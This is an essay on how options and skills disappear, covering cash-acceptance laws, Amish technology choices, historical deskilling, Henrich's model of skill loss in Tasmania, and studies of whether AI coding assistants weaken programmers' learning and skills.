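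Sweden has gone further than most countries in giving up cash. Only 5 per cent of Swedes used cash for their latest purchase in a shop, according to the *Payments Report 2026* (2026) from the Riksbank, the country's central bank. One in three businesses in the bank's survey did not accept cash, and about half of those had once done so. Swedish law treats cash as legal tender, but freedom of contract has let most shops refuse it, as the Riksbank's *Can shops refuse to accept cash?* explains. In the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* (2025), businesses that refused cash gave security as the main reason, followed by the time it took to handle and the difficulty of depositing the day's takings. Depositing can become harder as more shops give up cash, because banks then have less reason to provide places to deposit it, which makes cash a greater nuisance for the remaining shops.

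A legal right to an alternative can remain in force for some time after the alternative has stopped working well, as it did with cash in Sweden. Swedish banks must ensure that at least 99.7 per cent of the population lives within 25 kilometres of somewhere to withdraw cash. In 2025 the company that runs most of the cash machines took over its own deliveries, and between May and September up to 30 per cent of its machines were out of service at times. Some counties had only one or a few working, yet the banks still met the target, partly by counting supermarkets where only customers of two banks could withdraw money. The Riksbank also reports that the banks could remove 838 machines from the three largest cities without breaking the rule.

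Parliament then went further. Since 1 July 2026, food shops and chemists have had to accept cash at staffed checkouts, with some exceptions, and banks have had to give consumers places to deposit it, according to the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved*. The Riksbank noted that the official inquiry behind the law had also wanted people to be able to pay in cash for passports, driving licences and health care. Parliament left those charges out of the law but asked the government to look into some public services. A court had already ruled in 2015 that patients must be able to pay public health charges in cash. Fear of war and cyberattack probably contributed to the law as much as concern for choice did. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that the central bank had just advised households to keep 1,000 kronor per adult at home for emergencies.

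The euro countries are at an earlier stage. Cards overtook cash in their shops and other physical locations for the first time in 2026, accounting for 45 per cent of payments against 44 per cent for cash, according to EconoTimes' *Cards overtake cash in euro area shops for first time, ECB says* (2026). European Union lawmakers are negotiating a regulation that would require most shops to accept cash. EconoTimes' *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules* (2026) reports that they had not agreed on it by 10 November, when a member of the European Central Bank's board urged them to do so by the end of the year.

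Member governments set out their version in the Council of the European Union's *Legal tender of euro banknotes and coins* (2025). A shop could not put up a "no cash" sign, because such signs "could easily proliferate" until cash was little use. The shop could ask for cards on a sign, but would have to take cash from a customer who insisted. Unstaffed points of sale would generally be exempt, and companies that send regular bills, such as electricity suppliers, could exclude cash by a written contract if the customer freely agreed. The European Parliament's *Legal tender of euro banknotes and coins* is stricter about contracts. Any term excluding cash would have to be negotiated individually, and a business that refused cash on other grounds would have to prove it had a good reason. Under both versions, governments would have to plan for times when electronic payments fail.

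On 8 March 2026, Swiss voters approved a constitutional amendment obliging the state to supply the economy with cash, with 73.39 per cent of the vote (Šedová, *Swiss reject "cash initiative" but support constitutional guarantee of cash supply*, 2026). A rival proposal from a campaign group, under the slogan "Cash is freedom", won only 45.6 per cent (Bloomberg, *Swiss Put Cash Into Constitution to Guard Against Its Demise*, 2026). The government's booklet told voters that the amendment would not affect everyday life (von Wyl, *Cash In The Constitution*, 2026). A guaranteed supply of banknotes does little for customers whose local café refuses them.

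People who want to deal with public authorities offline have less protection. Legal scholars have begun to discuss a right to remain offline. *The Right to Remain Offline in the Digital Transformation Era* (Dao, 2026) defines it as the freedom not to be compelled to use the internet to exercise one's rights or meet everyday obligations. The Czech Senate considered adding a similar right to the country's charter of rights, along with protection for cash, but rejected the amendment in May 2026. *The Senate again rejected the constitutional enshrinement of the right to cash* (Šedová, 2026) reports that most senators objected that it would break international obligations and hinder the natural development of society. Courts have sometimes helped. In July 2025 a court in Frankfurt ruled that the German railway company could not require an email address or mobile number from people buying its discount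 tickets, because they had no real choice about handing over the data.

These cases count against Ellul's strong claim, since voters and parliaments have chosen to keep a less convenient option open. They are more consistent with the weaker claim that an option tends to disappear unless someone works to save it. Sweden acted only after cash had become rare, and its law covers food and medicine but not other purchases, such as haircuts.

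### How the Amish choose

The Amish, a Christian group in the United States and Canada, are the best evidence that people can refuse modern technology. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimates that their population more than doubled from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 411,000 in 2025. Very few outsiders join. The growth comes from large families and from the roughly 85 per cent or more of Amish children who choose baptism into the church as young adults.

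The Amish decide as a community which technologies to accept. Each church district, usually of a few dozen families, has a set of mostly unwritten rules called the *Ordnung*, which members discuss and reaffirm before communion twice a year. When someone starts using a new device, the leaders and members consider how it would affect the community. Around 1910 the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, decided against telephones in the home, but they later accepted shared ones in outdoor sheds, where people could call a vet without spending the evening on the phone. Most Amish may ride in a car but not own one, since car owners might drift away from their neighbours. Many districts forbid mains electricity but allow batteries or tools that run on compressed air.

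Deciding as a group also maintains demand for the services that members need. An Amish family that keeps a horse and buggy lives near hundreds of other families that do too, so a buggy maker and a harness shop have enough customers to stay open. A single family that gave up its car in an ordinary suburb would find neither business nearby.

The Amish are still far from self-sufficient. They buy land at market prices, use hospitals and hire drivers for long journeys. Many no longer farm. Some sell furniture to tourists, and many men in northern Indiana have worked in motorhome factories. They also rely on the government to make exceptions. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security, the federal pension system, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade, at about fourteen.

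That last exception complicates the retention figure, because someone who has left school at fourteen will find it harder to make a living elsewhere. Members who leave after baptism may also face shunning, in which relatives refuse to eat or do business with them. The Amish have kept their way of life open to their children partly by making other ways of life harder to take up, and some of those who stay might leave if leaving were easier.

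### Cohen's locked room

The Amish make up only about a tenth of one per cent of the population of the two countries, so their example leaves open how many other people could live as they do. The philosopher G. A. Cohen examined a similar problem in a 1983 paper, *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom*. He imagined ten people in a locked room with a single key. Any of them may pick up the key and walk out, but only one can leave, and none of them tries to. Cohen argued that each is free to go, because nobody would stop them, but only as long as the others don't go. He called the group *collectively unfree*.

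Cohen was thinking of workers who could stop working for an employer by opening a small shop. Many had done so, but the economy did not have room for every worker to do the same. Land sets a similar limit on self-sufficiency. Britain has about 28 million households and about 17 million hectares of farmland, much of it rough grazing. If a household needed two hectares to support itself, that land could support at most 8.5 million households. Any one family with some savings might manage to buy a smallholding today, but if millions tried, prices would rise beyond what most of them could afford long before the land ran out.

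So the fact that some people have gone back to the land doesn't show that everyone else could. But those who stay in town aren't necessarily forced to, since most of them have never wanted to leave. Cohen's room illustrates the problem of too many people leaving, which would use up the land. The village bus illustrates the problem of too few, which leaves nobody nearby to shoe a horse, lend a plough or show a newcomer how to use it.

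## How people and whole societies lost skills before AI

A family that wanted to plough with horses today would need a teacher, who would have had to learn from someone else. If nobody nearby knows how, the skill may have been lost in one of several ways. Writers tend to call all of these deskilling.

### Four kinds of deskilling

A bakery owner might buy a machine to shape loaves that the bakers used to shape by hand, then hire people who can learn to load it in a week. This is *job redesign*, in which an employer changes the work so that it needs less skill. If one of the old bakers stays on to watch the machine and after ten years can no longer shape a good loaf, that is *skill decay*. Shaping is an *unformed skill* for an apprentice who arrived after the machine and never learned to do it. If every bakery in the country buys the machine and the last hand bakers die without teaching anyone,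 the whole society loses the skill.

Any of these can happen without the others. A skilled baker who takes a job loading the machine might be bored at work but still bake well at home. If one baker loses the skill, it hardly matters to the country while hundreds of other people still shape loaves. And a society can lose a skill without anyone getting worse at it, if the children all learn something else.

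Job redesign, skill decay and unformed skills also need different evidence. Researchers can learn something about job redesign from job descriptions and wages. To detect skill decay or an unformed skill, they have to measure *unaided performance*, which is how well a person does a task without the tool. They also need to know whether the person could ever do it unaided.

### Braverman's machinists

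Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the classic account of job redesign, argues that employers break jobs into separate tasks to control workers as well as to raise output. Braverman, who had trained as a coppersmith, drew heavily on Frederick Taylor, an engineer who timed factory workers with a stopwatch. Taylor told managers to collect what their workers knew, plan the work in a separate office and give each worker daily instructions.

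One of Braverman's examples was the machinist, who used to read a drawing, decide how to cut the metal and guide the tool. After the Second World War, engineers developed numerically controlled machines, for which a programmer in an office put the cutting instructions on a tape. The operator only had to load the tape and watch the machine.

Splitting a job also saves wages, as the English mathematician Charles Babbage noticed in 1832. Suppose a piece of work takes eight hours, but only two of them need a craftsman, who earns £20 an hour. The work costs £160 if the craftsman does all of it, but £88 if someone on £8 an hour does the other six hours. Smith's pin-makers made more pins by dividing the work, but an employer can profit from dividing it even if output stays the same.

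Many sociologists and economists replied that skilled jobs were growing elsewhere. Professional and technical workers grew from about 4 per cent of the American workforce in 1910 to about 23 per cent in 2000. In a 2003 paper, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found that as computers took over routine tasks, American employers used more labour to solve problems and deal with people.

Both sides can be right. Suppose a town has 60 labourers with one year of training each and 40 craftsmen with four years each, an average of 2.2 years. Employers then replace all the craftsmen's jobs with ones that take six months to learn, and 30 of the labouring jobs with technical ones that take six years. The average rises slightly to 2.3 years, even though 40 jobs now need much less skill.

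Braverman had expected this reply. He thought it was no comfort to a machine operator that engineers now knew more. He also distrusted the official categories, which classed machine operators as "semi-skilled" and farm labourers as "unskilled", even if the labourers had spent years learning about animals, soil and tools. If he was right, the statistics missed much of the knowledge that independent living requires. Critics also accused him of nostalgia for craft work, but Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he had answered that charge in his introduction.

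Job redesign affects workers' independence because a machinist who knows the whole trade can leave and open a workshop, while someone who only loads tapes has few skills to start a business with. Many newer skilled jobs don't let people leave and work for themselves either. A radiographer has years of training but needs a hospital to use it.

### Pilots with the automation switched off

Airline pilots are a good test of skill decay because they must learn to fly by hand before they spend years supervising computers. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, mostly in aircraft whose computers handled the navigation.

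The 16 pilots could still handle the aircraft, though only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) turned off. On the arrival, they strayed more than ten knots from their assigned speed on 7 of 48 occasions with both off and 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could easily be chance. When they had to abandon a landing, they made fewer speed errors with both off (2 of 32) than with the flight director alone (12 of 32).

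Their navigation was much worse. The researchers took away the navigation computer and asked the pilots to use radio beacons, which they had all trained on but no longer practised using. Only one pilot got through without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all could still tune the radio, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next. Then the researchers gave each pilot a faulty altimeter, and 12 of the 16 followed it away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were working.

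Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not directly measure how much skill anyone had lost. But a 1971 experiment found much the same pattern in trainees who learned to fly on instruments, stopped for four months and were then retested. They kept most of their physical control of the aircraft but forgot many of the procedures.

The 2014 study also suggests that pilots may be able to keep their skills by following what the computer does. The researchers asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Perhaps these pilots had stopped following the computer years earlier and got out of practice, though they may always have been less careful.

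### Accountants who lost their software

People rarely find out what they have forgotten while the machine still works. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish company of almost 1,000 people that stopped using an accounting program after more than ten years. The program calculated how much value the company's equipment lost each year. Finnish companies can write off one amount in their accounts and another in their tax returns, and the program automatically kept track of the difference.

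In 2015 the company moved to a more general system that did not allocate these differences. The accountants had asked for certain features, but they couldn't ask for ones they didn't know about. They had heard that the new package left out a "luxury feature", but discovered only much later that this feature had allocated the differences. By then nobody had allocated them for two years, and the balance sheet no longer matched.

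Skill decay and unformed skills caused the same trouble in one office. One accountant had done the work by hand before the old software arrived but had forgotten how. A colleague had never done it by hand, and said she had not needed to think about such things because "the software was so perfect".

The accountants recovered with a lot of effort. They read the regulations, copied the old program's tax forms into a spreadsheet and checked their calculations against the program's historical data. They also wrote manuals for each other and took courses. For the hardest cases, the company hired consultants from the firm that had made the old software.

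Only three of the interviewees had worked with both systems, so the case shows that such a loss can happen but not how common it is. Its frequency may be hard to measure, because firms rarely switch off software that works. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, a 2023 article on accounting by much the same team, concludes that workers and managers may both fail to notice the loss.

### Drivers who follow the arrow

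Satellite navigation is a more familiar case, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in two computer mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees. The drivers had to find objects at the ends of the paths and, after one maze, draw a map of it.

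The study compared three measures of GPS habits with 11 measures of navigation. Nine of the 33 correlations were statistically significant, and all nine linked stronger GPS habits to worse spatial memory. People who had used GPS for more hours in their lives drew poorer maps (a correlation of −0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). These correlations account for only about 5 to 7 per cent of the variation between people, and the heavier users learned the mazes just as quickly.

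Thirteen of the drivers came back about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a larger decline in drawing the map (−0.52), but 13 people is a very small sample.

It is also possible that people who navigate badly use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot thought this unlikely, because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower. But these ratings were a poor guide to performance. In one maze, they were not significantly related to any of the results. In the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse on the test that followed. So drivers with poor spatial memory might have come to rely on GPS without knowing their memory was poor.

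Miola, Muffato and colleagues combined 18 studies in *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024) and found that GPS use was associated with slightly worse knowledge of the surroundings (−0.18) and a poorer sense of direction (−0.25), but had no clear relationship with how well people found their way. They judged that 69 per cent of the studies they reviewed had a moderate or high risk of bias. All five studies that asked people how much they used GPS found that heavier users knew their surroundings less well. Of the six experiments that gave people a GPS device and then tested what they had learned, two found better knowledge, two found worse and two found no difference. Experiments are the better test of cause and effect, so it is still uncertain whether GPS makes people worse at navigating.

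### Children with calculators

Calculators once caused similar worries, which seem to have been mostly wrong. Ellington's *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000) combined the results of 53 studies, and her expanded analysis in 2003 covered 54. Pupils who used calculators in both lessons and tests got better at calculation and problem-solving. When the tests did not allow calculators, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no sign that using them in lessons had held pupils back.

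An earlier review, by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart in 1986, found one exception. Fourth-grade pupils of average ability, aged about nine or ten, were still learning basic pencil-and-paper arithmetic, and they did worse at it if they used calculators for a long time.

Most of the pupils in these studies also had teachers who made them do sums by hand, and a pupil with a calculator still has to decide whether to multiply or divide. The Finnish software made such decisions for the accountants, and GPS chooses the turns for a driver. These differences probably explain much of why the outcomes varied. People seem to keep a skill if they learned it thoroughly first and still do the part that needs thought. Physical skills like steering fade less without practice than procedures do. But no study has compared these tools directly, and school experiments usually last weeks or months, while the pilots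 and accountants had relied on automation for years.

### How Tasmania lost its bone tools

The Finnish accountants could call a consultant who still had the skill, but a small, isolated society has nobody outside it to ask.

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more, including fishing nets, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes. The Tasmanians' ancestors had owned some of the missing items. At Rocky Cape, in the north-west, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone ones in layers about 7,000 years old, but only one for every 15 in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. The Tasmanians may have stopped making warm clothing too, since people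 probably used some of the bone tools to make it.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thought isolation itself might be the cause. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a model in which N people all try to copy whoever is best at a skill, such as making nets. Most copies are worse than the original. The typical learner falls short of the best net-maker by an amount α, but results vary, and β measures how widely. With enough learners, a few will be lucky or clever enough to beat the person they copied, and everyone can copy them next time. The average level of skill changes in each round by:

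Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first part is what the group loses through poor copying. The second is what it gains from having a choice of people to copy, because the best of 1,000 net-makers is likely to be better than the best of 100. The gain grows slowly, with the natural logarithm of N. The two parts cancel out when:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If there are fewer learners than N*, the skill declines. For a skill with α/β = 7, the critical number is e^6.423, or about 616. A group of 1,000 learners would improve at it by about 0.5β in each round, while a group of 300 would get worse by about 0.7β. Harder skills have a higher ratio of α to β and need many more learners:

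| α/β | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 4,000 people when Europeans arrived, of whom perhaps 800 were potential learners of any one skill, after leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not do the work. On these figures, Tasmanians would have kept a skill with a ratio of 7 and gradually lost one with a ratio of 8. This could explain why their stone tools, which were easier to copy, got slightly better while their bone tools disappeared. It could also explain why the bone tools never came back. People might have reinvented them many times, but the skill would have faded again because there were too few people to copy it well. The model does not assume that Tasmanians were less intelligent than other people.

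### Did Tasmanians need more tools?

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed. They might have found that grease and ochre kept out the cold better than clothes did, or that seals and seabirds were more worth catching than fish. Henrich answered by comparing the Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar climate and also hunted seals. The Ona and Yahgan had fishing nets, sewn capes and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps to make. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in touch with their neighbours to the north.

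The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians' technology was adequate for the way they lived, and that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on environment than on population size. Henrich defended his model, which links population size to technology, against Read in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006). In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and three colleagues argued that Henrich's model and others like it produce this link only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. One doubtful condition is that everybody can find the best net-maker and learn from them, because a boy who learns from his father gains little from the hundreds of other net-makers on the island.

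Other evidence is more consistent with Henrich's argument. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. In a 2013 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, groups of two to 16 players learned to make an arrowhead and a fishing net in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at keeping both skills.

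The number of learners probably matters, but Tasmania is weak evidence for the exact formula. Nobody has measured α or β for a real bone tool or fishing net, and almost any loss will fit the model if researchers can choose the ratio of α to β afterwards.

### Kayaks from Baffin Island

A small group can also lose a skill through bad luck, if the few people who have it die before they can teach it. The paper *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* argues that large populations are better protected against this.

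The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, who numbered perhaps a couple of hundred, seem to have lost several practical skills. For part of the nineteenth century they lived without kayaks, bows and arrows, or the pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. In 2011, Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich attributed this to an epidemic that killed many of the older people who knew how to make them. The Polar Inuit had good reason to want these tools back, because they had trouble hunting caribou and catching fish without them. In the 1860s, a party of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to make the tools. Their new kayaks were broad like those of Baffin Island rather than slim like the west Greenland type, which is good evidence that they learned from the visitors instead of rediscovering the skill themselves.

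People without such visitors may recover more slowly. Henrich cites the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, who reported in 1912 that the Banks Islanders of the South Pacific had lost the skill of making canoes. By the middle of the nineteenth century some of them had begun to build canoes again, but the new ones were cruder than the old and not good enough for travel beyond the local islands.

Contact with outsiders can therefore preserve a skill for a group even when very few of its members have it. Suppose that making a certain net has a ratio of 7, so it takes about 616 learners to keep the skill going. An isolated band with 300 adults will slowly lose the skill even if all of them make nets. A country of 60 million will keep it even if only one person in 50,000 makes nets, provided those 1,200 net-makers can all learn from each other.

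Heritage Crafts, a British charity, keeps a list of traditional crafts at risk. In 2017 it classed making cricket balls by hand as extinct in Britain, although workers in India still stitched them. It also declared traditional wooden sieve making extinct after the last maker retired, but a craftsman in Somerset took it up again within a couple of years. A family that wants to live independently would still have to find a practitioner willing to teach each skill it lacked.

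## Evidence that programmers are losing coding skills

Coding by hand won't become an endangered skill any time soon, because millions of people learned it before AI agents arrived and most of them are still working. But many now write far less code themselves, so their skill may decay, and beginners who start with an agent may never acquire it. Researchers have run several good experiments on how AI affects learning to code, but hardly any on whether experienced programmers lose the skill.

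### Learning Trio with and without an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. All used the programming language Python at least once a week, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio.

After a short warm-up exercise, the programmers had up to 35 minutes to do two tasks. They had to write a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran, then write code that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half had an AI assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole answer if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on what pieces of code did, why they failed and how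 Trio worked. The quiz didn't require writing code, because Shen and Tamkin did not want to penalise small syntax errors that anyone could look up.

According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the programmers with AI averaged 50 per cent and those without it 67 per cent. The difference reported in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would appear only about one time in a hundred. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

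The assistant didn't save much time either. Its users finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did. Some users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find faults in code. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical AI user had run into one. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned to debug by working through these errors. They had not planned before the experiment to compare types of question, so this result is less certain than the overall one.

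They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for all the code and used it as the answer | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
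| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Got the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33 per cent, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 69 per cent, close to the average for programmers who had no AI. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored no better than people who pasted it.

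These results don't show that AI is harmless if people ask it enough questions, because the groups are very small and the programmers chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Someone who wants to know why the code works might have learned more under any conditions.

The programmers in the experiment had no prior knowledge of Trio, so the study measured how they learned a new skill, not whether they lost an existing one. *Agents That Teach* (2026) nevertheless cites the result in a discussion of "skill atrophy", and other writers have made the same mistake. InfoQ (2026) quotes a better reading from the blogger Tom Smykowski, who pointed out that the study shows how AI affects learning unfamiliar things, not how it affects programmers in general.

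The study also lasted about an hour, so the AI users might have caught up within a week of using Trio at work. On the other hand, they used a chat assistant, and an agent would have left them even less to do. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect.

### Students who didn't recognise their own code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computing students from two American colleges 50 minutes to build a web game, a version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Some students had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave at most five lines of general example code at a time, so they had to write the game themselves.

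The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Then the researchers asked everyone 12 questions about the code they had just handed in, and the students with the agent did worse on most of them:

| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
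| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The students who used the agent could barely recognise their own programs, doing little better on the snippet questions than the half they would have got right by guessing. That may not matter much, since a newspaper editor can do the job without remembering every sentence. Not knowing what a piece of code is for is more serious. But the agent's users could predict the effects of a change as well as the other students, perhaps because those questions were too easy or because they understood how the game behaved without knowing how the code produced that behaviour.

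The students then had 20 minutes for a surprise task, which was to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button. None of them could use the agent, so they had to write the code themselves. They all had the limited chatbot, however, so the task did not quite test unaided performance.

The students who had used the agent did about as well as the rest. Balepur and colleagues estimate that better starting code raised the agent group's scores by about 18 percentage points, while poorer understanding lowered them by about 20. These estimates come from a statistical model, and confirming them would require a second experiment. They suggest that someone who loses access to an agent still benefits from any good code it wrote.

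*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar trade-off among 55 programming students. Those who used AI scored 89 per cent on the coding tasks, while the others scored 69 per cent. Immediately afterwards, 24 per cent of the AI users could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4 per cent of the others.

Both studies measured how well students knew one program after one sitting. A person can forget the details of a program and still know how to write another, so neither study shows that anybody became a worse programmer.

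### Developers who won't work without AI

Experienced programmers are harder to study, partly because many no longer want to work without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, discovered this when it tried to repeat an experiment from early 2025, in which experienced developers took 19 per cent longer over their tasks when they could use AI. The new study began in August 2025 with 57 developers, who had a median of ten years' experience. They listed jobs they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

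By February 2026 METR no longer trusted the results of its study. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30 and 50 per cent said they kept some tasks out of the study because they might have to do them without AI. One developer did not finish any of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It believes the developers stayed away mainly because they expected more from AI than before, but that the lower pay probably contributed. Since both changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the refusal was due to the lower pay.

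Refusing to code without AI is different from being unable to. One developer admitted to avoiding jobs that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. The time saved is a good reason not to do them by hand, but the developer evidently expected to be able to. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Ruth Henshaw's neighbours could have said something similar about weaving once the mill at Waltham was selling cheap cloth.

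METR's figures also give a rough idea of how well these developers could still work without AI. Those who had been in the first study took an estimated 18 per cent less time on jobs with AI, which means they took about 22 per cent longer without it. The uncertainty is large (the true effect could be anywhere from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more), and the developers had held back the jobs they most dreaded. Even so, people who had lost the ability to program would have needed much more than 22 per cent extra time.

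However, developers who are unwilling to do long jobs can later become unable to do them. A developer who avoids every 20-hour job for five years gets no experience with the kind of work that most requires practice.

### Engineers who say they are out of practice

Some experienced programmers say the loss of coding skills has already started. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports on a post Karpathy wrote in January 2026. In November he had written about 80 per cent of his code by hand, but by December an agent was writing 80 per cent of it. He said his ability to write code by hand was slowly atrophying. He added that reading and writing code are different abilities, so a person can remain good at reviewing code they could no longer write.

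Karpathy had been programming for about two decades and had switched only weeks before, so what he noticed was probably rustiness, which might disappear after a few days of practice.

In *Stack Underflow*, an essay in the magazine *The New Atlantis*, Malouf (2026) describes getting stuck almost at once on a coding test he took half for fun. Malouf is a software engineer at a large technology company and has been coding for more than ten years. He understood the problem well enough to teach the solution, but he could not write it in Java and gave up.

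Writing Java from memory depends on recalling many arbitrary details in the right order, as the radio-beacon procedures did, and people seem to forget these first. It is not much like steering, so this result only looks like the reverse of what happened to the airline pilots, who could still steer but had trouble with the thinking.

Malouf's story is also weaker evidence than it looks. Engineers have long complained that job interviews test them on puzzles they never meet at work, and many practise for weeks beforehand. An engineer with ten years' experience who had never used AI might have failed the same test. Malouf had no earlier score to compare with, and engineers who pass such tests seldom write essays about it.

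Programmers can also misjudge how AI affects them. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, note that the developers in METR's first experiment thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster, when it had made them slower.

Surveys reach many more people, but they mostly measure how much practice programmers get. *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a European job board's survey from late 2026, which received 15,729 responses. Of the respondents, 45 per cent wrote half or less of their code themselves, and 16 per cent wrote less than a tenth. Vella and Blincoe surveyed 95 professional engineers twice, in October 2024 and April 2025, and 82 per cent said they spent less time writing code when they used AI. Vella and Blincoe also asked about skills but have not yet published the answers.

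Experienced programmers seem to notice a bigger difference with AI than newer ones. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) asked programmers to rate their work with and without AI. Those with at least five years' experience gave lower ratings with AI on 22 of 26 items, compared with 14 for the rest. These ratings show how programmers see their work but don't test their skill. Whether they lose skill probably depends largely on which parts of the job they hand over. An agent that also decides how to divide up a problem is more like the Finnish accounting software than a calculator.

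To settle whether programmers are losing coding skills, researchers could test experienced programmers without AI, let them work with agents for a year or two, and then test them again without AI. No published study seems to have done this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) found similarly limited evidence on AI and lost skills across all professions, consisting of one disputed medical study, a comparison with aviation, and some small or correlational results.

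Such a study would be difficult to run. It would need a second group of programmers who agreed to avoid agents for the whole period, and METR could not get enough people to avoid them even for half their tasks. Some would probably break the agreement. In an early trial of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

In 2023, Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month, which accidentally tested how programmers would work without it. *Beyond Code* (2025) mentions research that found no significant overall change in what Italian programmers produced on GitHub, although they closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). But ChatGPT was only four months old and could not do a whole job by itself, so a similar ban today would be a much harder test.

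The claim that experienced programmers are losing their skills is plausible but unproven. The lack of proof isn't very reassuring, because agents have been writing most of some people's code for only about a year, while the Finnish accountants had relied on their software for more than ten.

### Fewer beginners

Even if every working programmer kept their skills, new programmers would eventually have to replace them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 20 per cent since late 2022. Schools that taught programming in a few months have also suffered. One, Momentum Learning, closed in April 2024, and its co-founder blamed AI's effect on entry-level jobs.

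AI cannot be the whole explanation. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022 and could do little of a junior developer's job at first. Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and they cut back when interest rates rose. But more of the job board's respondents thought that AI made it harder for junior developers to compete (49 per cent) than easier (28 per cent). *'AI is changing what it means to be a software developer'* (Hale, 2026) also reports on a study in which junior workers feared for their long-term careers.

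A shortage of junior jobs is bad for young programmers, but it doesn't by itself threaten the survival of programming skills. So many people learn to program that, in Henrich's model, losing even a fifth of them would make little difference. It matters more whether the remaining beginners learn to write and debug code themselves.

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of what developers write about AI online, quotes a commenter who called it a "Catch-22" that using AI well takes engineering experience, which people gain by doing the work that AI now does for them.

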